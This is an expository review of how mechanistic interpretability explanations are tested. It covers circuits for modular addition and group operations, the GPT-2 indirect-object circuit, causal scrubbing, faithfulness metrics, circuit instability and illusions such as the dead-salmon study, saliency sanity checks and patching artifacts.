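When Zhong and colleagues gradually increased the strength of attention, networks switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm at a point that depended on the network's width. Only about a third of the single-layer networks that learned the task placed the numbers on circles, and Zhong and colleagues left the others mostly unexplained. Their work was exploratory experimentation much as Steinle describes it. It showed that Nanda and colleagues' account did not cover every network that learns the task, but it did not refute that account for the network Nanda and colleagues had studied.

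### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the Clock and the Pizza are versions of a single algorithm. They began with a hypothesis based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which implies that a number from 0 to 11 is determined by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. For example, only 11 leaves remainders of 2 and 3. They expected networks to split addition into smaller problems whenever the modulus could be factored, so that addition modulo 12 would become addition modulo 3 and addition modulo 4.

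Early results supported this hypothesis, because the networks tended to learn frequencies that divide the modulus. But many networks learned only one such frequency, along with others that did not divide the modulus, and the neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike. McCracken and colleagues therefore loosened the hypothesis. In their new version, each frequency narrows the answer down to numbers close together on its circle, and a few frequencies are enough to single out the right one.

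The looser hypothesis still made the risky prediction that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. This prediction held for the networks over a wide range of moduli.

In a companion study, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of Zhong and colleagues' own networks, one Clock and one Pizza. They grouped the neurons by frequency and looked at their values before ReLU. In both networks, these values formed almost the same flat disc of midpoints, the pattern expected of a Pizza. Across hundreds of new networks, neither of Zhong and colleagues' measurements always separated the two designs. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

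That conclusion seems too strong. The two designs still differed statistically on every measure in the study, and some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention also contained a term like the one the Clock uses. Zhong and colleagues had themselves suspected that hybrids exist. The evidence fits a range of related solutions, and whether they count as one algorithm depends on how detailed the description is.

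Mathematical work in 2026 has turned to why the waves appear. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how a network's random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron adopts. But *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a neuron trained on its own does not have to settle on a single frequency.

### Two explanations for shuffled cards

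Modular addition forms what mathematicians call a group, a set of actions that can be combined and undone without leaving the set. The six ways of reordering three cards form another small group. In this group order matters, because swapping the top two cards and then the bottom two gives a different result from swapping the bottom two first.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used representation theory to extend the Clock to all finite groups. This theory describes each action as a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to performing one action after the other. For example, if the positions in a deck of three cards are the corners of an equilateral triangle, every shuffle is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2 × 2 matrix can describe.

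In the algorithm they proposed, the network multiplies the matrices for its two inputs, then multiplies the result by a matrix that undoes a possible answer. If the answer is right, the matrices cancel and the triangle ends up where it started. The score is the trace of the final matrix, which is the sum of the numbers on its main diagonal. The trace is 2 when nothing has moved, 0 for each of the three reflections, and −1 for each of the two rotations by a third of a turn, so the right answer scores highest. For modular addition, the trace is 2 cos(x + y − z), twice the Clock's score.

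Chughtai and colleagues tested this mainly on the 120 ways of arranging five items. The traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's output, and using only those traces as the output lowered the loss by 70%. When they removed the part of the neurons' activity that matched the product of the larger matrices, the loss rose from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, worse than random guessing. They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups.

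Stander, Yu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They too first noticed that the neurons matched particular representations. Then they plotted the neurons' values before ReLU and saw that one neuron took only a few distinct values, each corresponding to a coset. Cosets are the equal-sized sets into which a smaller group divides a larger group that contains it. For example, the six shuffles of three cards form three cosets of two, according to where the top card ends up.

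A simplified neuron shows how a network could use this. Suppose the ace starts on top, and the neuron checks whether two shuffles in a row leave it there. The first shuffle moves the ace to position 1, 2 or 3, which adds 1, 0 or −1 to the neuron's total. The second shuffle brings the card in position 1, 2 or 3 to the top, which adds −1, 0 or 1. The total is zero only if the two positions are the same, so any other total means the ace is not on top. Other neurons make similar checks for other cards and positions, and together they identify the final order.

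A computer search through all the smaller groups found that over 99% of neurons, in 228 networks trained on permutations of five or six items, fitted a coset pattern at least partly. Stander and colleagues then tested a prediction of their theory. If the network only has to detect whether a total is zero, ReLU loses useful information by turning negative totals into zero, so replacing it with the absolute value should improve performance, even though the network was not trained that way. The replacement reduced the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³, which the matrix account gave no reason to expect.

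The two accounts had been hard to tell apart because they can produce the same scores. A network could count how many cards each possible answer puts in the right place, without multiplying matrices. For three cards, the right answer gets 3, three wrong answers get 1 and the other two get 0. Subtracting 1 gives 2, 0 and −1, which are the traces from the triangle. Stander and colleagues proved a more general version of this connection, so the match between traces and output was not evidence for matrix multiplication over coset counting.

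### Proofs of accuracy

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that each account had captured part of the mechanism. In terms of the triangle, a neuron's input depends on how far along a fixed direction one corner lands. That value comes from the matrix for the shuffle, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. It is also the same for every shuffle that sends the corner to the same place, which produces Stander and colleagues' cosets. Neither group had worked out how the neurons fit together. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit has at least one neuron for every pair of corners, and that these neurons all use the same direction.

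This also explained why the networks Chughtai and colleagues studied learned one representation of the five-item group much more often than another with matrices of the same size. The first permutes only five points, so its circuit needs 25 neurons (5 × 5). The second needs ten points and therefore 100 neurons.

Wu and colleagues tested the new account by turning it into a proof of the network's accuracy, using a method that *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) introduced. A program builds an idealized network that follows the explanation exactly. It calculates how far the right answer's score leads the others in the idealized network, and the most by which the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. For any input where the lead exceeds that difference, the real network must also be right. The real network's accuracy is therefore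 at least the share of inputs that pass this test.

The network has 14,400 possible inputs (120 × 120), so running it on all of them gives its exact accuracy. The proof is a useful test of the explanation because a good explanation should make the proof faster than running every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to assess both accuracy and simplicity. If an explanation is vague, the two networks could still differ greatly, and if it merely lists every case, the proof saves no time.

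Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the group of permutations of five items. Checking every input took 2.20 seconds on average, while their proof took 0.75 seconds. The proof guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of the networks but guaranteed nothing for about half. In many of the networks where it failed, they found that the neurons measured along different directions or that some pairs of points were missing. A proof based only on cosets gave a lower bound of 0% accuracy for every network.

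They warn against reading too much into that zero, since they had to translate an informal explanation into a program and may have made overly pessimistic assumptions. Their criticism of the earlier experiments is more damaging. They repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not have been using the coset method as described, and got similar results. Passing those interventions was therefore weaker support for the coset account than it seemed, although failing them could have refuted it.

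Two theoretical papers support Chughtai and colleagues' emphasis on representations. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) prove that two-layer networks with tiny starting weights learn one basic representation at a time. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses how two-layer networks learn such representations for any finite group. Both study idealized training, and the second assumes that the network trains on every possible pair, so no new pairs are left to test it on.

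### Why the first explanations passed their tests

Ablation was good at showing which parts of a network mattered, but the rival explanations were mostly the same on that point. Removing the larger representation should ruin the network whether its neurons multiply matrices or recognize cosets. The explanations differed on what happens inside the ReLU layer, which Nanda and colleagues and Chughtai and colleagues had both left largely unexplained.

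There were also signs that the explanation was incomplete. In the main group of neurons that Chughtai and colleagues studied, the product of the two matrices accounted for only 11.3% of the variation, and 12.1% matched nothing in their algorithm. They suggested that the unexplained part was a by-product of multiplying with ReLU, and showed that removing it did no harm. This was reasonable, but it made the unexplained part seem unimportant when it might have been a clue to how the layer worked.

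Chughtai and colleagues studied seven groups, using two kinds of network and several random starts, but this variety did not expose the problem because they examined each network in much the same way. Stander and colleagues made progress on the same networks by looking at a different quantity, the values before ReLU. Once they had a rival hypothesis, they could design the absolute-value test, which would have made little sense without one.

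Zhong and colleagues found something new by varying the network, so no single way of exploring works best. A rival hypothesis isn't always necessary either. Wu and colleagues discovered the gaps in their own account because their proofs failed. Chughtai and colleagues also helped by reporting the puzzle about the two representations, which gave a later theory something to explain. This is a good argument for Feest and Devezer's advice to publish awkward results along with attractive ones.

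### From toy networks to large models

These results do not show how a large language model adds numbers or writes an essay. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis took a great deal of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to one task in small networks. Arithmetic also has an exact mathematical structure that a network can exploit, which most writing lacks.

Even among toy networks, findings about one network applied only partly to others. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with the same design and training data learned different representations when started from different random weights. They concluded that studying one network is not enough to understand others, though they hoped a "periodic table" of common features might exist for real tasks.

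The proofs may not transfer well either. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token passages, so nobody can check a language model on every input, and a proof that didn't require this would be very valuable. But *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* studied a tiny transformer that picks the largest of several numbers and found that small unexplained errors build up and weaken the guarantee. A large model would have many more of these errors.

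The lessons about method are more likely to carry over to language models. Stander and colleagues had a small network, every possible input and well-developed mathematics for the task, and still found it very hard to be confident in their conclusions. Researchers who propose circuits in language models have none of these advantages, so they have at least as much reason to doubt an explanation that fits the output and survives ablation.

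## Tests of proposed circuits in language models

GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads. They called the task indirect object identification, since Mary is the indirect object of "gave". They chose it partly because a person can state a simple method for it: list the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the one that remains.

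The model gives every possible next word a score. Wang and colleagues subtracted the wrong name's score from the right name's, and the average difference was 3.56 over sentences built from 15 templates. A difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

### Tracing the circuit backward

Wang and colleagues began at the output. They replaced the signal that one attention head sends directly to a later part of the model with the signal it would send for a sentence containing three unrelated names. If the correct name's lead over the other name changed a lot, the connection mattered. They then looked at which words the head attends to, guessed what it does and tested the guess with an experiment. After that, they moved on to the heads that influence it.

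This search first led to three heads that raise the score of "Mary". They attend mostly to "Mary", so the researchers guessed that these heads copy whatever name they attend to. To check, they calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The researchers called these heads name movers.

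Four earlier heads steer the name movers away from "John" and towards "Mary" by moving information about the second "John" to the end of the sentence. These four rely on heads that detect the repeated name. Some of those attend from the second "John" to the first. Others are induction heads, which continue "ABABA" with "B" and depend on heads that copy information about each word to the word after it.

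Some of the researchers' findings did not fit the simple method. Two heads lower the correct name's score, perhaps to limit the penalty for confident mistakes. When the researchers switched off all three name movers, the lead fell by only 5%, because other heads began to perform the same function. The researchers added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Someone who had started with this ablation might have concluded that the name movers were unimportant. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* later found that models also compensate for removed heads on ordinary text, though imperfectly.

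### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

A circuit is faithful if it performs like the whole model. To measure this, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every attention head outside the circuit with its average over sentences with three unrelated names. The average logit difference between the correct and incorrect names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of it.

A faithfulness test can miss a spare mechanism. If a model has two copies of a mechanism and needs only one, a circuit containing one copy is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher removes that copy from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still works. A complete circuit should therefore keep matching the model whenever the same heads are removed from both. The circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, too many to test. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads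 produced only small differences between the circuit and the model. But the circuit failed the hardest version of the test, in which the researchers built up subsets head by head to make the difference as large as possible. The difference reached 3.09, almost the size of the model's original lead.

Minimality means the circuit contains no unnecessary heads. Every head passed, but the standard was low. A head only had to change the lead by 1% of its original value after the researchers had removed some other set of heads, and they could choose that set to suit each head.

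A simpler circuit, which left out the backup heads and the two heads that lower the right name's score, came within 0.1 of the full model's score gap between the right and wrong names. The full circuit differed from the model by 0.46, so a comparison based on faithfulness alone would have favored the less complete explanation.

The best evidence for the circuit may be its prediction that repeating the right name should confuse the model, if the model finds the answer by detecting repetition. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the insertion. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the errors. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also left most of the model's neurons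 unexplained, although the model cannot do the task without them.

### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) offers a general way to test such explanations. The researcher draws the hypothesis as a diagram of simple calculations and matches each calculation to a part of the network. The diagram implies that some activations are interchangeable. Suppose the hypothesis is that one part of the network checks only whether the first number in a list is greater than 3. The lists (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both pass that check, so swapping that part's activations between them should not hurt the network's performance. Any part that is irrelevant under the hypothesis can take its activation from any input.

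The procedure works backward from the output, choosing replacements at random from those the hypothesis permits. It makes all the replacements at once, throughout the network, and the researcher then measures how much of the original performance remains.

*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to a small model made of two layers of attention heads. If "Dursley" has appeared earlier in a text, the model should continue a later "Durs" with "ley". On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks "ley" with the piece of text before it, "urs". At the second "urs", an induction head in the second layer looks for that mark, finds "ley" and copies it.

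On text where this trick is likely to help, the model's loss was 0.160. It rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received unrelated text, and the standard account of these heads recovered 35% of that 0.053 increase. Tested separately, the claim about what the heads copy recovered 90%, the claim about the marks 79%, and the claim about what the heads search for 51%.

The researchers then loosened the hypothesis by letting the induction heads use the average effect of every first-layer head, which raised the score to 62%. Letting the heads match up to three consecutive pieces of text instead of one raised it to 76%. The score reached 91% when the researchers left the marking head unrestricted, along with the first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current piece of text. In the final version, they restricted the marking head again and assumed that the copy-finding heads act as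 if they attended only to the current piece. This version recovered 86%.

The researchers preferred the final hypothesis, which scored 86%, over one that scored 91%, because the final hypothesis was more specific. A hypothesis that everything matters permits no replacements and automatically scores 100%, so a high score is little evidence for a hypothesis unless the test could have shown its claims to be false.

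The percentages are also hard to interpret because they can be high even when the loss is worse than that of a constant guess. Redwood Research also studied a transformer that judges whether a string of parentheses is balanced, and its most detailed hypothesis recovered 72% of the performance, with a loss of 1.22. Only 26% of the strings were balanced, and a model that gave every string a 26% probability of being balanced would have a loss of 0.57. The percentage is high because 0% is set at the loss with shuffled labels, which is 4.30 because confident wrong answers are heavily penalized.

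An incorrect hypothesis can also score well if its predictions are usually right. In the first version of the parentheses hypothesis, two heads check whether the numbers of opening and closing parentheses are equal. This version recovered 88%. Adding that these heads also check whether the string begins with an opening parenthesis raised the score to 93%. Because the two versions usually agree, nobody could tell from the 88% what was missing. Redwood Research also warns that ignoring parts of a model that suppress the right answer can hide other omissions. This may be why the simpler Mary-and-John circuit scored so well.

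One of the method's authors later admitted being confused about what the scores mean. In another comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, co-author Buck Shlegeris called negative results its core contribution and welcomed the team's decision to abandon interpretability because of them. Neel Nanda worried that the method set too high a standard for a circuit. Whether it does depends on what is claimed for the circuit. An explanation that recovers 35% may still identify an important mechanism, but it should not be presented as how the model does the task.

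### Statistical tests of six circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideal properties of circuits into statistical tests.

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the examples. The test allows anything from 40% to 60%.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining model's performance on each example should be unrelated to the full model's.
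- **Minimality:** removing any connection in the circuit should matter more than removing at least 90% of irrelevant connections, which the researchers obtained by adding random paths to the circuit. They corrected for the number of connections tested, as geneticists do for variants.

The tests covered six circuits. The correct form of two was known, because a program had generated the transformers' weights from written instructions. Researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. One of these completes variable names in the documentation of Python code, and another continues "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

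| Circuit | Origin | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence | Built from a program | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Finding the proportion of x's | Built from a program | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Induction | Discovered in a toy model | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Python documentation | Discovered in a toy model | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Indirect object | Discovered in GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |
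| Later year | Discovered in GPT-2 small | Failed | Failed | Failed |

A circuit that fails these tests can still have value. A circuit that did very slightly worse than the model on every sentence would fail the equivalence test, while one that did much better on half the sentences and much worse on the other half would pass. Passing can also be weak evidence, because a circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data show a departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests miss such a departure.

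They therefore also compared the discovered circuits with random ones. The two GPT-2 small circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections, which would be very unlikely if researchers had picked the connections by luck. But the researchers could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the later-year circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

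Shi and colleagues found, surprisingly, that removing either of the two GPT-2 small circuits did more damage than removing the entire model. This happened when they replaced activations with those from a similar sentence, but not when they set them to zero.

### How the ablation changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how measures of a circuit's faithfulness depend on the ablation method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. Researchers can remove whole attention heads or single connections, intervene at every word or only at certain words, and replace activations with zeros, averages or activations from another sentence.

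Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but obtained the 87% by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections at the word positions that the circuit specified, which matches the original claim more closely, the median score was well over 100%. The circuit then favored the right name more strongly than the full model did. Other reasonable choices lowered the score, sometimes below zero.

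A circuit's score also depends on whether the researcher averages the leads before or after converting them to percentages. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's lead is 2 on both. The circuit's average lead is 80% of the model's (2 ÷ 2.5), but the average of the percentages for each sentence is 125% (50% and 200%). Miller and colleagues also got substantially higher scores on the real circuit when they averaged the percentages, and a few sentences had percentages in the tens of thousands.

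The correct ablation method depends on the purpose of the test. In the transformer that finds the proportion of x's, one connection carries only information about word positions, which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's activation with one from another input changes nothing, so the connection counts as part of the circuit only if the test sets the activation to zero, which destroys the information. In GPT-2 small, setting activations to zero also tests how the model determines that a name should come next. Replacing them with averages over similar sentences preserves that information and tests only how the model picks the name.

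Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method partly defines the task. A report of a faithfulness score is therefore incomplete unless it names the method, and a researcher who chooses the method after seeing several scores runs into the problem Gelman and Loken call the garden of forking paths. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of statistical research, reports that researchers still do not agree on how to judge whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general.

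### Circuits that change with the data

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work, so researchers now often use programs that estimate each connection's importance, average the estimates over many examples and keep the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat the resulting circuit as an estimate from a sample, like a poll result. They repeated the search on 100 random resamples of the data, using three tasks and three language models.

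They measured overlap by dividing the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in either. The average was 0.56, which is equivalent to two circuits of 100 connections each sharing about 72. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

Changing the program's settings could have a larger effect. For the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one combination of settings gave a circuit with 10 connections and another gave one with 28. The circuits shared only three connections, but their answers differed from the full model's on similar shares of examples, 20% and 19%. A researcher who tried only one combination would have had no reason to suspect that a very different circuit could do as well. Méloux and colleagues caution that such instability doesn't prove that several circuits are equally correct, because some of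 it may be noise.

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) shows that some of the variation between circuits found from different samples comes from how the usual program estimates a connection's effect on the output. The program changes the input gradually from one sentence to another, then multiplies the connection's total change in activation by the output's average sensitivity to it. Suppose the activation does not change in the first half, when the sensitivity is 3, and rises by 2 in the second half, when the sensitivity is 1. The program's estimate is 2 × 2 = 4. The paper instead multiplies the change by the sensitivity at each step and adds the results, which gives (0 × 3) + (2 × 1) = 2. With this correction, circuits from different samples overlapped as much as before or more.

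They also explain at least some of the extreme scores for individual sentences. A faithfulness score is the circuit's effect divided by the model's, so when the model's effect is close to zero, a tiny error produces an enormous percentage. The score for such a sentence is a poor measure of the circuit's quality.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher studied a task about singular and plural verbs in GPT-2 small and identified the circuit for each sentence separately. The sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. Méloux and colleagues had found that circuits were fairly stable after paraphrasing, with an average overlap of 0.80, but they averaged over many sentences, which may have hidden such groups. Wu, Tonin and Cevher argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited. That goes further than their evidence,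 since unlimited templates could still share a small number of circuits, as the two groups suggest.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that averaging can hide separate mechanisms. They ran a standard search on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a mixture of two tasks, adding numbers and tracking which object is in which box. The resulting circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, where 1 means matching the full model. But a circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the box task, and one found on the box task alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit consisted mostly of connections from these two circuits, so its high scores were not evidence of a single mechanism.

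Even within one task, a circuit found on one variant may not work on another. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants, such as active and passive versions of a sentence, across three models. In 43 pairs, each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. When only one circuit works on both variants, it may contain the other's mechanism plus something extra, so the 7 pairs are the clearest evidence of different mechanisms.

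### Does early testing favor simple hypotheses?

One objection to requiring early tests is that researchers may settle for an idea that is easy to state. Rai and colleagues give this objection some support. They call the standard search "hypothesis-driven" because it assumes that a model handles every example of a task in the same way. The search can return only one circuit, and a faithfulness test won't reveal that it should have returned two. *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* acknowledges a similar limitation in related causal tests, where researchers who test the wrong hypotheses may miss the structure that is there.

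Wang and colleagues picked a task with a simple solution, and most later studies of how to test circuits have reused it. The task is now so familiar that GPT-5 can describe its circuit when asked, as *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) shows. This makes it a doubtful test of whether an AI agent can discover circuits. Few people have tried to test a circuit for a task whose expected steps nobody can write down, such as judging whether an argument is convincing.

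But early tests also showed that some hypotheses were too simple. The standard account of induction was easy to state, but it scored 35%, so researchers looked for what it had left out. Wang and colleagues tested their guesses throughout the search and still found backup heads that nobody had predicted. In both cases, the researchers treated a poor or surprising result as a reason to explore further. The objection applies more to tests at the end of a project, when a passing score is a reason to stop.

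Rai and colleagues propose adding some exploration before the circuit search. Their method groups examples by which connections matter for each one, then looks for a separate circuit in each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses and check whether the circuits behave differently. This can reveal that a single named task involves several mechanisms. But the method still starts from examples collected for that task, so it would not show what else the same mechanisms do.

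## Explanations found in random networks and other illusory findings

Researchers who look for a circuit usually know that the model has some mechanism for the task, because it performs the task. They can check a method for false positives by applying it where there is nothing to find. Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) did this in *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*. They put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. A common type of analysis found a cluster of apparent activity in the salmon's brain.

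### A false positive in a dead fish

The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels and records a signal from each. Bennett and colleagues compared each voxel's signal while a photograph was on display with its signal during rest. They counted a voxel as active if noise alone had less than a 0.1% chance of producing such a large difference. They tested 8,064 voxels, so they should have expected about eight false positives, and they got 16. They also ignored any group of fewer than three active voxels, but this gave little protection because false positives often appear in clumps. Neighboring voxels tend to have similar noise, partly because the analysis smooths the image.

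When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no voxel was active, even after they relaxed the threshold from 5% to 25%. All the major software packages already included such corrections. In the journal version of the study, they reported that 67 of 260 brain-scan studies published in *NeuroImage* in 2008 had not used one, and neither had 33 of 42 researchers at a conference poster session. They suspected that researchers skipped the corrections because they did not want to risk losing their results.

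Craig Bennett first analysed the salmon data while preparing a talk on this problem with a colleague, according to Stanford Law School's *What a dead salmon reminds us about fMRI analysis* (2009). He expected some false positives but said he was astonished to find three of them together on the midline of the fish's brain. In a living subject, that location would have made the result look more credible.

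The salmon's apparent brain activity was due to chance, so a second scan would probably have shown false positives in different places. Many illusions in interpretability recur whenever the analysis is repeated, because they reflect something real, such as a pattern in the input, that the researcher mistakes for something the network has learned.

### Patterns that come from the input

Saliency maps are meant to show what influenced a network's answer. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several kinds on Inception v3, a later relative of InceptionV1. They replaced the network's trained weights with random ones in 17 steps, working backward from the output. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change as the weights are replaced.

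Gradient maps, the simplest kind, show how strongly the network's answer would respond to a small change in each pixel. These maps changed when the weights were randomized. But Guided Backpropagation, which computes the gradient but discards negative values along the way, produced nearly the same map even when every weight was random.

Some other methods roughly multiply each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 1 and 1, and a random network gives them gradients of 0.3, −0.7, 0.5 and −0.2. The products are 0, 0, 0.5 and −0.2, so the map is blank where the image is black and shows something where the image is bright. In Adebayo and colleagues' maps, the outline of a bird remained visible after they randomized much of the network. But the pattern of positive and negative values stopped correlating with the original map almost as soon as they began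 randomizing, which someone looking only at the outline would have missed.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorized the labels and could only guess on new images, yet several methods still produced plausible maps for them. Some maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that involves no network. A network could reasonably use a bird's edges to identify it, so a viewer who expects an explanation can easily see one in such a map.

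A method that fails this check on one kind of image may pass on another. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. Photographs of a single object, such as a bird, are a poor test because a map of the edges may look much like a map of what matters.

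Language models can also preserve patterns from their input. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and to copies with random weights. Another language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether the words marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature. The scores for the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest Pythia model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest.

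A random transformer can do this well because it starts with the same numbers for each occurrence of a word, such as "Wednesday", and passes them through the same random weights. An SAE can therefore find a feature for "Wednesday", and the description "the word Wednesday" will be accurate. The researchers checked this with a version of the trained model that received new random numbers every time a word occurred, and its scores fell almost to chance.

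The features still differed. In trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract things, while features in random models stayed tied to one word or a few. The usual score measures how accurate a description is, so it doesn't distinguish simple features from abstract ones. The researchers don't claim that SAEs find only what random networks contain. They mention an earlier study of chess models in which SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

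In a language model, then, the text itself can supply the "signal of structure" that Olah and Jermyn look for.

### A neuron whose meaning changes with the dataset

Researchers can also misread a trained network if they examine it with only one kind of text. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the last layer of BERT, a Google language model. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events on particular dates, and those from novels described people taking things out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

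To check that they weren't imagining these patterns, the researchers had two annotators examine sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set was random. Both annotators found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons but in only 4 of 29 random sets, so the patterns were real. However, they also agreed on a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions, so the patterns were not specific to neurons. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets.

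Much of this happens because BERT represents similar sentences with similar numbers. The sentences with the highest activation in a dataset are therefore probably close together, and they may share a pattern even if high activation doesn't represent that pattern in general. In another dataset, the top sentences may share a different pattern. The four datasets were largely separate in BERT's representations, since a simple classifier could usually identify which dataset a sentence came from.

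Some patterns held in more than one dataset. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activation rose. They found such a trend for 27.0% of word-neuron pairs in novels and 22.7% in one set of Wikipedia passages, but for only 7.4% in both. They had discovered the problem when they tried to confirm their early interpretations on a second dataset, and they recommend using several.

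### Patching that activates a dormant pathway

Activation patching can show whether a change inside a network affects its output. But Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) found in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that patching can also create the effect it appears to reveal. This can happen when researchers patch along a single direction, which may combine many neurons, and leave the rest of the layer's activations unchanged.

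Their simplest example is a network with three units that returns its input unchanged. For an input of 1, the units have the values 1, 0 and 1. The output ignores unit 1, counts unit 2 twice and counts unit 3 once:

0 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1

Only unit 3 carries the input to the output. Unit 1 varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. Unit 2 is dormant, meaning it stays at 0 for every input but would affect the output if something changed it.

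Suppose a researcher patches from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines units 1 and 2 equally. The two units add up to 5 for the first input and 1 for the second, so the patch adds 2 to each of them. The units become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch used a change in the disconnected unit to activate the dormant one, but the researcher could wrongly conclude that this direction is where the network stores its input. If units 1 and 2 formed a layer, replacing the whole layer would set them to 5 and 0, and the output would stay at 1.

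Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. They trained a direction in one layer of neurons so that patching along it would make the model act as if the two names had swapped places. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from that layer. Patching along the direction reduced the correct name's lead over the other name by 46.7% on average, but replacing the whole layer increased the lead by 8%.

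This layer has 3,072 neurons but passes only 768 numbers to the rest of the model, so at least three quarters of its dimensions are disconnected. When the researchers removed the disconnected part of their direction, its effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. In the same test, the effect of a direction in the residual stream fell only from 140.7% to 127.5%. An effect above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

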